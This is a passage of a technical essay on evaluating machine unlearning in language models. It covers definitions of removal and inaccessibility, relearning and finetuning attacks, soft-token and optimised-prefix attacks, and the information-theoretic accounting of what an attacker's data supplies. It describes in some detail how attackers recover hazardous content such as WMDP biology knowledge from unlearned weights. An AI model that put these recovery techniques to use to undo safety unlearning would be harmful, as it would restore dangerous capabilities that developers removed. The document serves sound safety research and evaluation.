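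$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U.$$

$M$ does not change differences that don't affect predictions on the forget set. Along the other directions it has positive eigenvalues, and a difference along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows by a factor of $1+\lambda$ at every step. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The theorem shows that the average squared distance between the two models' predictions eventually exceeds $c(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $c$ and $\rho$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the step size. If both models were within $\tau$ of the same retrained model, this distance would be at most $4\tau$, so at least one of them has failed once it exceeds $4\tau$.

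The exponential growth is weaker evidence that the order of training matters than it first appears. By the same algebra, a single model's error on the forget set also grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. In this setting, gradient ascent eventually drives almost any model away from any fixed reference, whatever the order of its training stages. The order therefore matters in practice only if models diverge within the few steps developers would actually take, which Yu and colleagues tested experimentally.

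The theorem also assumes that both models should match the same reference. This is reasonable if the forget set is the whole of $B$, because only $A$ remains in either case. But if the forget set is only part of $B$, retraining in the two orders produces two different models. A definition that fixes the training algorithm, including the order, would give each unlearned model its own reference. The unlearned models could diverge even if each matched its own reference.

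The experiments avoid this problem. They used five base models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, each finetuned on four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or fourth in training, while the other datasets kept their order. Leaving out the refusals therefore gives the same training sequence every time, so the four versions of each model share one reference. All 20 finetuned models then went through one epoch of gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO without the comparison to the original model.

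The table gives the results for gradient ascent. Each number is the fall in the average log probability of refusals, including 20 rewordings, so a higher number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
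| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The models forgot least when the refusals came last, immediately before unlearning. In Qwen 14B, refusals became more likely. Forgetting was weakest with this order in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions are Qwen models with SimNPO. Unlearning also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for Llama 13B and Qwen 14B the loss differed by over 20% between orders. Some pairs of models that began with nearly identical predictions diverged, so their starting predictions don't fully explain the differences.

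This is good evidence that the order of training affects what local methods do within a few steps. It doesn't show how far any of the models was from a retrained model, because the experiments didn't compare them with one. Yu and colleagues also ran most configurations only once. When they repeated the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four seeds, the uncertainty was small for the first few steps and then grew.

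The result doesn't cover three kinds of method. The first uses information from the retain set, as gradient difference and RMU do. The second changes the original training to prepare for deletion, for example by splitting the data among several models so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. The third provides certificates that rest on stronger assumptions or more access, as Guo and colleagues' method for linear classifiers does. Yu and colleagues reply that methods using retain data are hard to scale, because more complex data require more retain data. They argue that no unlearning method can be local, work without the training history and match retraining all at once. A developer unlearning its own model normally has the training history, so a method that works without it is convenient but not necessary.

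### Leaving out the examples or the whole concept

Even with a known order and unlimited computing power, somebody has to decide what the retrained model should leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction between "untraining" and "unlearning" gives two different answers. Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the dataset $D$ that express some concept or behaviour, and let the forget set $S_F$ contain some of them. The two goals are then

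$$\text{untraining:}\quad U(A(D)) \approx A(D \setminus S_F),$$

$$\text{unlearning:}\quad U(A(D)) \approx A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that the distributions are hard to tell apart. Untraining is the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition under another name. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues offer only a sketch and leave the measure of closeness open. The two goals coincide when the forget set already contains every example of the concept.

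A dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly, illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets those two circles right because it learned about circles from the many others in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong and everything else right. The example assumes that a model trained without any circles or stars could not classify them.

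Whether untraining changes an answer depends on how much the model relied on the particular example. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score for an example with input $x$ and label $y$,

$$\Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x)=y] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D\setminus\{(x,y)\})}[f(x)=y].$$

A picture of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, because a model would be unlikely to call it a chair unless it had seen that label in training. An ordinary picture of a cat has a score near zero. If no example in the forget set has much influence on any prediction, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged, just as most deletions leave the k-means centres unchanged.

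The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on an experiment. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers, in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the compliant wordings, the target. In four orders, only the target wording became less likely, which they call superficial forgetting. In the other two, both of which began with the target wording, the other compliant wording became less likely too. They call this deep forgetting and prefer it. But the other wording was in the retain set, so a model retrained without the target wording would still have learned it. By the standard of untraining, the superficial result is therefore closer to correct, and the deep one removes too much. The deep result is better if the goal is to unlearn compliance with unsafe requests.

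The same ambiguity affects tests. A membership inference attack is meant to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that supports a claim of untraining, but the model may still retain the concept from other examples. A method can also achieve one goal without the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments with corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corruption.

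Even when a researcher names the reference model, it may not be possible to make the comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be impossible to specify $S_{\text{full}}$, and that a few examples don't determine which concept they represent. Two circles and a star, for example, could equally represent "shapes" or "shapes drawn in white". Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, have no natural set of examples, and their definition doesn't cover these abilities.

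They also note that researchers working with large pretrained models often don't know which training examples produced a behaviour, and that their forget sets may not have been in the training data at all. In that case $D \setminus S_F$ is $D$, and untraining requires no change to the model, however much information about the subject it can produce. Benchmarks with invented facts, such as TOFU, largely avoid these problems because their designers wrote every example that mentions the facts.

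## What does it mean for content to be hard to extract?

Inaccessibility doesn't require a retrained model as a reference, but it does depend on who is trying to get the content out. A complete claim of inaccessibility has four parts:

- the content, including what counts as having extracted it;
- the attacker's access, which may cover only queries and replies, or also the activations, or the weights themselves;
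- the attacker's aids, such as examples from the forget set or a copy of the original model;
- the budget, such as a number of queries or training steps.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks that the access, aids and budget allow, and let $\text{Score}(a)$ measure how much of the content attack $a$ gets from the unlearned model. The content is inaccessible to these attackers at level $s$ if

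$$\text{Score}(a) \le s \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A}.$$

A natural choice for $s$ is the score that the same attacks reach on a control model.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes an attacker who can download the unlearned weights, has neither the original model nor the retain set, and may finetune on at most 400 samples for at most 150 steps. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) considers a much weaker attacker, who types ordinary questions in various formats and sees only the replies. In its experiments, unlearning methods struggled even against this attacker.

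### Changing one part at a time

Whether content seems hard to extract can depend on what counts as extracting it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an attack added an optimised string of tokens before each four-choice biology question from WMDP. The model scored 53.9% when the experimenters took the answer letter with the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they checked the answer it wrote out. An attacker who can get the right letter may therefore not be able to get a usable explanation.

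How hard content is to extract also depends on the attacker's access to the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a news question about the year of a party, to which the correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a new decoder attached to one of its later layers produced 2005. Similar decoders recovered substantial content on three benchmarks, so the correct year was probably not luck. The decoders were trained on part of the forget set and tested on the rest, so this attacker needs some of the forget set as well as access to the model's internal layers.

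Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, varied the aids while keeping the unlearned models fixed. The table gives their leakage scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, averaged over three forget-set sizes. Lower scores mean less leakage.

| Attacker's finetuning data | Retrained model | NPO | RMU | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
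| Retain data | 0.071 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.331 |
| Forget data | 0.085 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.755 | 0.497 |

Before any attack, RMU leaks less than NPO and even less than the retrained model, but it leaks the most against an attacker with both kinds of data. The retrained model's score barely changes under the same attacks, so the attack data alone explain little of the recovery.

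Chen and colleagues explain why an attacker with only retain data is often weaker. In a linear layer with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $z_i$, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j.$$

If retain data never activate input $j$, then $x_j = 0$ and finetuning on them does not change this weight. Any change that unlearning made to the weight therefore survives until the attacker finetunes on data that activate the input. Gradient ascent is an exception in the table, since finetuning on retain data recovered more than finetuning on forget data. Gradient ascent had damaged the model most, and the retain data probably repaired general abilities that the model needs to answer any question.

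The finetuning budget is easy to state but hard to compare between papers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on data filtered to remove dangerous material resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of finetuning. That is about 67 times the 150 steps used in *Dual-Space Smoothness*. But a step can process a few examples or thousands, and a higher learning rate moves the weights further per step, so the number of steps means little without the rest of the training recipe.

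### Highest score over a set of attacks

The most direct measure takes the best result that any attack achieves. Deeb and Roger write it for an attacker who holds some of the forgotten facts, $T$, and tries to recover others, $V$:

$$\max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

Here $U_{T\cup V}(\theta)$ is the model after unlearning both groups of facts, and the average is over random ways of dividing the facts into those groups. The developer looks for the method $U$ that minimizes this maximum.

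Experimenters can try only some of the possible attacks. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran 500-step relearning attacks at several learning rates and took the highest score. That score is a lower bound on what the whole class of attackers could achieve, and adding another attack can raise it but not lower it.

The maximum score across attacks can also rise by chance. Suppose a model guesses on 157 four-choice questions, the number in each of Deeb and Roger's test splits, and an experimenter tries 20 independent attacks. The average score will be 25%, but the best of the 20 will typically be about 31%. Running the same attacks on a control model shows how much of the maximum is due to chance.

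### Steps and examples needed to relearn

Another measure is how long the attacker has to train. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), the recovery time under an attack $a$ is the first step at which the expected loss on the attack data falls to a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; a) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

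For a family of attacks, the relevant number is the shortest recovery time in the family. An experimenter can also count the fewest different examples the attacker needs. Steps are part of the attacker's budget, and examples are part of the aids. The two counts can differ widely because training can reuse the same few examples many times.

The number of steps needed to relearn content can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Language models compute attention by multiplying two sets of values, called queries and keys. If an attacker multiplies the weights that produce the queries by 32 and divides those that produce the keys by 32, the products stay the same, and so do the model's replies. Rosati and colleagues did this to a very small language model after unlearning. Relearning then took 25 steps instead of 280, with the same data and choice of learning rates. They ran this comparison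 with only one random seed, but it shows that a step count can depend on the developer's arbitrary choice of scale for the weights.

One simple experiment multiplies the fixed inputs of a trainable layer by a number $s$, which has exactly the same effect on relearning as multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$. A model can therefore look resistant in a test at a single learning rate when the attacker only needs a different rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested prevented relearning when the attacker could try a wide enough range of learning rates.

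Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, because the number alone doesn't show whether the attack uncovered the content or taught it again. Rosati and colleagues' unlearned models needed 252 steps on average to relearn the target task, while control models that had never trained on it needed only 75. Since models with nothing to forget learned faster, the 252 steps can't simply measure how little was left.

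Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, criticise earlier work for measuring relearning in seconds, and instead add up the error over the whole attack. If $\Phi_t$ is the error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on it, the relearning convergence delay over $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(\Phi_t - \Phi^*\right).$$

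Suppose one model has an excess error of 0.5 until step 10, when it drops to zero, while another starts at 1 and halves its excess error at every step. Both get below 0.001 at step 10, but the delay, which is the sum of the excess error over the steps, is 5 for the first and about 2 for the second, because the second recovers most of the content early. For a convex loss, Tran and Woo bound the delay by the starting excess loss multiplied by a number that measures how hard the loss is to minimize with gradient descent. A method can therefore raise this bound by making the model harder to train, even if it removes nothing.

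### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues measure the length of the prompt instead of the amount of training. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), they define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text $y$ for a model $M$ as

$$\text{ACR}(M,y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where the bars denote length in tokens and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce $y$ exactly, when it always picks the most probable next token. If 6 tokens are enough to produce a quotation of 24, the ratio is 4. The text counts as memorised when the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1. This excludes the trivial attack of pasting in the whole text and asking the model to repeat it.

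Nobody can search all possible prompts, so a program starts with five random tokens and adjusts them, using gradients to pick promising changes. If the resulting prompt works, the program tries again with one token fewer. Otherwise, it tries with five more. The prompt it finds may be longer than the shortest one that works, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio. Computing the gradients requires access to the weights, but a search without gradients did only slightly worse and found the same general pattern.

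In the 2024 tests, the program never found a prompt shorter than its target when the target was a random string of tokens or a news sentence published after training. For famous quotations, it found one almost half the time on a model with 1.4 billion weights. The measure also detected content that direct questions missed. After 16 steps of gradient ascent on TOFU, a small model could no longer exactly complete any answer it was meant to forget, but a considerable share of these answers still had a ratio above 1, meaning that a prompt shorter than the answer could produce it.

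The threshold of 1 is a convention. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, and a good language model needs only a few bits per token to encode ordinary prose, so in principle a short prompt could specify a longer text that the model had never seen. Judging by the news sentences, the search doesn't find such prompts in practice, and Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio with another compressor's instead of with 1. They also mention "count from 1 to 1000", a short prompt with a very long reply that nobody would call memorised.

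The ratio works better for a poem or a news article than for knowledge that people can express in many ways. In 2025 Feng and colleagues adapted the search to find short strings that led to correct answers on WMDP. NPO slightly reduced the success rate when the model chose between the four answer letters, but increased it when the model wrote out the answer. The researchers conclude that a positive result strongly suggests the information is present, while a negative one is inconclusive.

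### Two encrypted files

All these measures can show great difficulty for an attacker while the weights still contain everything. Encryption gives a clean example. Suppose someone encrypts a message $M$ of 10,000 random bits with a random 128-bit key $K$, keeps only the encrypted file $C$, and destroys the key. Anyone who had the file and the key could read the message, so the uncertainty about the message given the file, $H(M \mid C)$, is at most the uncertainty about the key. Therefore

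$$I(M;C) = H(M) - H(M\mid C) \ge 10{,}000 - 128 = 9{,}872 \text{ bits}.$$

Nearly all the information is still in the file, but no feasible attacker can read it if the cipher is sound. Trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years. Even then, the attacker would have up to $2^{128}$ possible messages and couldn't tell which was right, because the original message is random bits. If the message were in English, usually only one key would produce sensible text.

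Now suppose the owner uses a random 10,000-bit key once, adding it to the message bit by bit (equal bits give 0 and different bits give 1), and then destroys the key. For any message and any file, exactly one key turns the message into the file. All keys are equally likely, so every file is equally likely whatever the message was. Therefore $I(M;C) = 0$, and no amount of computing can recover the message from the file.

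Both files look like the results of 10,000 coin tosses, and no feasible test can tell them apart, because they differ in how the owner made them. The short-key file satisfies inaccessibility but not removal, and the long-key file satisfies both. Protecting the short-key file depends on an assumption about the cipher that a discovery could overturn, while protecting the long-key file requires no assumption about what attackers can compute.

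An unlearned model resembles the short-key file only in principle. A cipher's user picks the key at random from a known and enormous number of possibilities, and cryptographers have spent years trying to break the standard ciphers. Unlearning methods have no such key, and the change that restores the content may be easy to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that attackers have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of finetuning steps.

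### Information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change this by fixing a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that an observer can use. The observer sees $X$ and predicts $Y$, and a rule $f$ assigns the probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the loss of the best available rule:

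$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information is the improvement over predicting without seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only feasible rules, an observer with the short-key file ($X$) can do no better than guess one bit of the message ($Y$), so the usable information is practically zero. After decryption, it is one full bit.

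Processing data can't add mutual information, since $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$ of the data alone, but it can add usable information. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, a cipher whose private key could be worked out from its public key with unlimited computing power. A message encrypted this way therefore has the same mutual information with any $Y$ as the plain text, but a person or a language program can predict far more from the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about ordinary machine learning, where turning text into good numerical features adds no information but makes the existing information easier to learn from.

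Someone who decrypts the short-key file with a surviving copy of the key also brings in up to 128 bits of outside information, while breaking RSA from the public key takes only more computation. A relearning attack usually involves both outside information and more computation, since training can make information in the weights more usable and the training data add information of their own.

Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ is simple. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) use simple classifiers to estimate how much information about whether a text was in the forget set is shared by the internal representations of the original and unlearned models. Their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value shows that information remains. They suggest that a value near zero might serve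 as a certificate of unlearning, but a stronger classifier might still find information that the simple ones missed.

A measurement of usable information applies only to the chosen observer. In Rosati and colleagues' small model, unlearning reduced the usable information about the target labels from 0.457 to 0.115 nats for a simple classifier. Rescaling the queries and keys made relearning 11 times faster but left this figure unchanged. The same classifier extracted 0.140 nats from a network with random weights, because the input text contains clues to the label. The 0.115 nats therefore need not be knowledge that survived unlearning.

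### Is difficulty enough?

Making content hard to extract may be enough for safety. A company that keeps the weights private only has to stop people who type questions. The four-part statement also specifies the threat, and a single successful attack within the stated limits refutes the claim. Developers can make extraction harder by using more computation. Lee and colleagues add noise to the weights of an unlearned model, then train the noisy copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Adding more noise means this training takes more computation, but it also slows relearning. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the content, and it used 60–80% as much computation as retraining.

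The main objection is that such protection is temporary. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers can keep them and wait for better methods and cheaper computing. The developer can choose the attack budget specified in its claim but can't control the resources attackers will have. *Deep Ignorance* questions its own budget on similar grounds, calling 10,000 steps "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

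A claim that covers every attack within 10,000 steps includes attacks nobody has invented yet, so a new attack that succeeds within that budget shows the claim was always false. If attackers can run a million steps, the claim may still be true but no longer offers protection. A proof would rule out successful new attacks within the stated budget, but not attacks with larger budgets. According to Rosati and colleagues, such a proof would need a lower bound on recovery time for every attack in the family. To get that bound, a developer would have to limit how much progress training can make at every stage of every permitted attack, and measurements of the released model alone don't provide such a limit.

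## When does a successful attack supply the content itself?

Every recovery attack combines the unlearned weights with whatever the attacker brings. When the content comes out, either of them could have supplied it.

### Dividing the credit

Let $K$ be the content, $W$ the unlearned weights and $T$ the attacker's aids. An attack computes its output from $W$ and $T$, perhaps with some random choices, so the output can't carry more information about $K$ than $W$ and $T$ hold together. A standard rule for mutual information, the measure in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, splits this total in two:

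$$I(K; W, T) = I(K; T) + I(K; W \mid T).$$

The first term on the right is what the aids reveal by themselves, and the second is what the weights add for someone who already has the aids. A successful attack shows that the left side is positive, but only the second term concerns the weights.

In the WHO example, the founding year is equally likely to be 1948 or 1949. If the attacker finetunes the model on a page that gives the year, the first term (information from the attacker's data) is one bit and the second (information the weights add) is zero. This holds for model G, which no longer contains the fact, and for model H, which only hides it, because H's weights can't add anything to a year the attacker already has. The attack succeeds on both models, so it can't distinguish them. If the attacker instead finetunes on pages about rivers, the first term is zero, and reliable success over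 many such facts has to come from the weights.

Weights that are useless alone can also become informative when combined with the aids. Suppose an unlearning method tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, swaps 1948 and 1949 wherever the weights store the year. The stored year is then right half the time in either world, so $I(K;W) = 0$ and the method satisfies Deeb and Roger's definition. A record of the toss alone also gives no information about the year, so $I(K;T) = 0$. But somebody who has both the weights and the record can work out the year, so $I(K;W \mid T) = 1$ bit. The same thing happens with the file encrypted with a one-time key if the key survives.

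A positive last term therefore does not always refute a claim of removal. It does refute the claim if the aids are independent of the content and the weights taken together, because then $I(K;W \mid T) = I(K;W)$. Ordinary text meets this condition if the attacker chose it without looking at the model or the content. A log of the unlearning run or a copy of the original model does not. If the year can be recovered from the original model, an attacker who holds that model already has the whole bit, whatever the unlearned weights contain.

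### The same attack on a control model

Experimenters can't compute these terms for a language model, but they can run the attack on a control model that never had the content. Its weights $W_0$ add nothing about $K$ to what the aids reveal, so $I(K; W_0 \mid T) = 0$. Anything the attack gets out of the control model beyond guesswork must come from the aids. If the attack scores 50% on the control model and 80% on the unlearned one, the unlearned weights are the obvious explanation for the other 30 points.

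The comparison assumes that both models make equally good use of the aids. The control model's score is only a lower bound on what the aids contain, since a better model might have got more from them. A weak control model therefore exaggerates the contribution of the unlearned weights. If unlearning has damaged the model, the comparison can understate that contribution, because the damaged model may learn poorly from aids that a healthy control model would use well.

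*UNO* (2025) uses such a control for image generators. It trains the unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 images from the forget set, measures how much the share of forgotten images in the model's output changes, and makes the same measurement on a retrained model. In the test on handwritten digits, the forgotten class is the digit 1. The 20 images themselves show what a 1 looks like, so the unlearned model's change means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's.

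When the content consists of separate facts, an experimenter can also score the attack only on facts the attacker wasn't given. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives the attacker part of the forget set and reports that the attack recovers little of the rest. This scoring method works only if the supplied facts don't help anyone infer the others.

Material used in an attack can contain the target content even if the model never produces it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) state the ideal that a retrained model shouldn't recover the target content after finetuning on harmless data. They then test two finetuning sets on models that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. The target questions describe an author and ask for the full name, and only the exact name counts. One finetuning set has other questions about the same ten authors. The other asks for the full names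 of different authors in the same style as the target questions.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long finetuning on the first set recovered nothing, although that set contains the names. Finetuning on the second set brought back names within a few updates. In the published example, the target question asks who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the first set states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born there. The second set doesn't contain his name, and nobody could guess it exactly from other authors' names. The success with the second set is therefore good evidence that the weights still held the names.

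Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to sentence structure. The name questions about other authors score 0.45 for similarity to the target questions on a measure that counts character edits, while the other questions about the same authors score 0.23.

### Learned input vectors

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A person typing a prompt can only choose among the embeddings of real tokens, but someone with the weights can feed in any numbers and adjust them by gradient steps until the model produces a chosen text. An input vector learned this way is called a soft token. Because the weights stay fixed, success looks like proof that the text was in them. Several earlier papers used soft tokens to argue that unlearning had failed.

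Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) tested that inference with a control model in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They appended soft tokens to TOFU questions and trained the tokens for up to 3,000 steps to make the model give the expected answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of tokens, up to 16. The table shows the average number needed, with standard deviations.

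| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Original (trained on TOFU) | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 ± 3.97 | 3.21 ± 3.87 |
| Gradient difference | 3.06 ± 3.34 | 3.11 ± 3.40 |
| NPO | 3.11 ± 3.27 | 3.12 ± 3.27 |
| Trained to refuse | 3.40 ± 3.20 | 3.33 ± 3.09 |

Three other methods also fall between 3.06 and 3.40 for Llama 2. The Llama 2 model in the first row had never seen the invented authors, and the attack extracted their details from it about as easily as from the model trained on them. The Llama 3 control is a little less certain because that model came out after TOFU.

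No pair of models differed significantly. The lowest p-value, 0.509, came from comparing the refusal-trained Llama 2 with the original. This is weak evidence that the models are equal, because given the spreads in the table, a difference of 0.45 tokens with that p-value implies only about 47 measurements per model, and a comparison of that size would usually miss a difference of one token. But the case against the attack doesn't require the models to be exactly equal, only that the attack succeeds on a model that cannot know the answers.

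Experiments with random strings show, without any statistics, that an attack can supply the content itself. Chen and colleagues drew characters at random from the 94 printable ones, so each carries about 6.6 bits and no training document could have helped. A single soft token could produce over 150 such characters, or nearly 1,000 bits, and ten soft tokens could produce over 400 characters. The soft tokens held all of that information because they were optimised to produce the target text, so $T$ already contained $K$ before the model produced anything.

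Other work has measured how much one vector can carry. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also trains an input vector that makes an unchanged model reproduce a chosen text word for word. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, separate the vector's contribution from what the model could predict anyway. If $H_{\text{LM}}$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode a text by itself, and $H_{\text{LM+vector}}$ the number it needs when the vector comes first, the information gain is

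$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM+vector}}.$$

With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one vector could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The information gain was similar, at about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The vector supplies a roughly fixed number of bits, which cover more text in a book because the model's general knowledge of English makes the words easier to predict. The maximum was also 1,568 tokens for fan fiction published after October 2024, which the model can't have seen, although it had probably seen many of the books.

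In those measurements, the model received the correct preceding text at each step. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) got a frozen model to output hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass without that text, using only two learned vectors.

Because one vector can hold so much, an auditor learns little from counting soft tokens. Even if a TOFU answer had 60 tokens and each needed the maximum of 15 bits, it would need only 900 bits, far less than one vector can hold, so the vector can supply the whole answer whether or not the weights already contain it. With 10,000 training steps instead of 3,000, Chen and colleagues could produce every answer with one or two soft tokens. If the weights had memorised a text, $H_{\text{LM}}$ would be lower, and an experimenter can measure that without training a vector.

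This doesn't mean the unlearning methods worked. In the same paper, manually paraphrased prompts in a chat format revealed all of the unlearned information in the published model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. A paraphrased question doesn't contain its answer, so this attack gives much better evidence about the weights than the soft tokens do, even though it is far weaker. Chen and colleagues also think that part of the target text might be enough to train a soft token. If so, whatever the model added beyond that part could again count as evidence about the weights.

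### Questions that teach each other

Relearning attacks usually finetune a model on data other than the target text, and experimenters often assume that a model can't learn the forget set from retain data. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and finetuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved significantly, although it had never seen the facts needed to answer them.

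They attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the benchmark. The model may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or picked up the question writer's habits, such as what kind of option tends to be correct. It may also have learned related facts about the same authors. If the 500 training questions were sampled individually at random, about 92% of the held-out questions would concern an author who also appears in the training data. With 100 training questions, about 37% would. Keeping all the questions about an author on one side of the split would prevent only the last of these problems.

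If the retain questions help anyone predict the held-out answers, they have a positive $I(K;T)$ under the accounting rule. An unlearned model's improvement is then no evidence of hidden knowledge if it is only as large as this help would produce. The questions can help much less when the answers are exact names, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, than when they are choices between four options.

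Feng and colleagues also found that relearning needs fewer examples when the finetuning data has the same format as the unlearning data. They used one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on full documents, then finetuned each on retain data in both formats. They count this as information injection too, because the evaluator has to know something about how the unlearning was done. But knowing the format doesn't reveal any facts about biology. Like the record of the coin toss, it makes the weights easier to read without containing the content. A developer could fairly object that real attackers may not know the format, but that objection concerns inaccessibility, since the content still comes from the weights.

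### Could a hundred tokens carry the answers?

Prompts made of real tokens might also supply the content themselves, though they can carry far less information than soft tokens. Łucki, Wei and colleagues searched for a string of about 100 tokens to place before every WMDP biology question (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2024). This prefix raised an RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. They concluded that the prefix had elicited knowledge that unlearning never removed.

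Feng and colleagues replied in 2025 that the prefix might have contained the answers. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, and getting 55% of roughly 1,300 questions right would take

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold $100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500$ bits, so the answers would just fit.

This overstates how many bits are needed. A quarter of the answers come free by guessing, and a message that is allowed to be wrong about nearly half the questions can be shorter still. If the correct options are random, the smallest number of bits per question that permits an error rate of $D$ is

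$$R(D) = 2 - h(D) - D\log_2 3,$$

where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. For an accuracy of 53.9%, $D$ is 0.461 and $R(D)$ is about 0.27 bits. The 1,273 questions then need only about 350 bits in total. A much cruder code, which spells out 39% of the answers and leaves the rest to guessing, needs about 980. The prefix therefore had up to four times the necessary room, and on capacity alone Feng and colleagues' objection is stronger than they made it.

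But a prefix large enough to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Ten ordinary passages of text can hold many more bits than a 100-token prefix, and that doesn't mean they contain the answers to a biology test. The answers would also have to get into the prefix during optimisation, and Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Getting those six right would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point, whereas the prefix raised it by 24 points, or about 300 questions.

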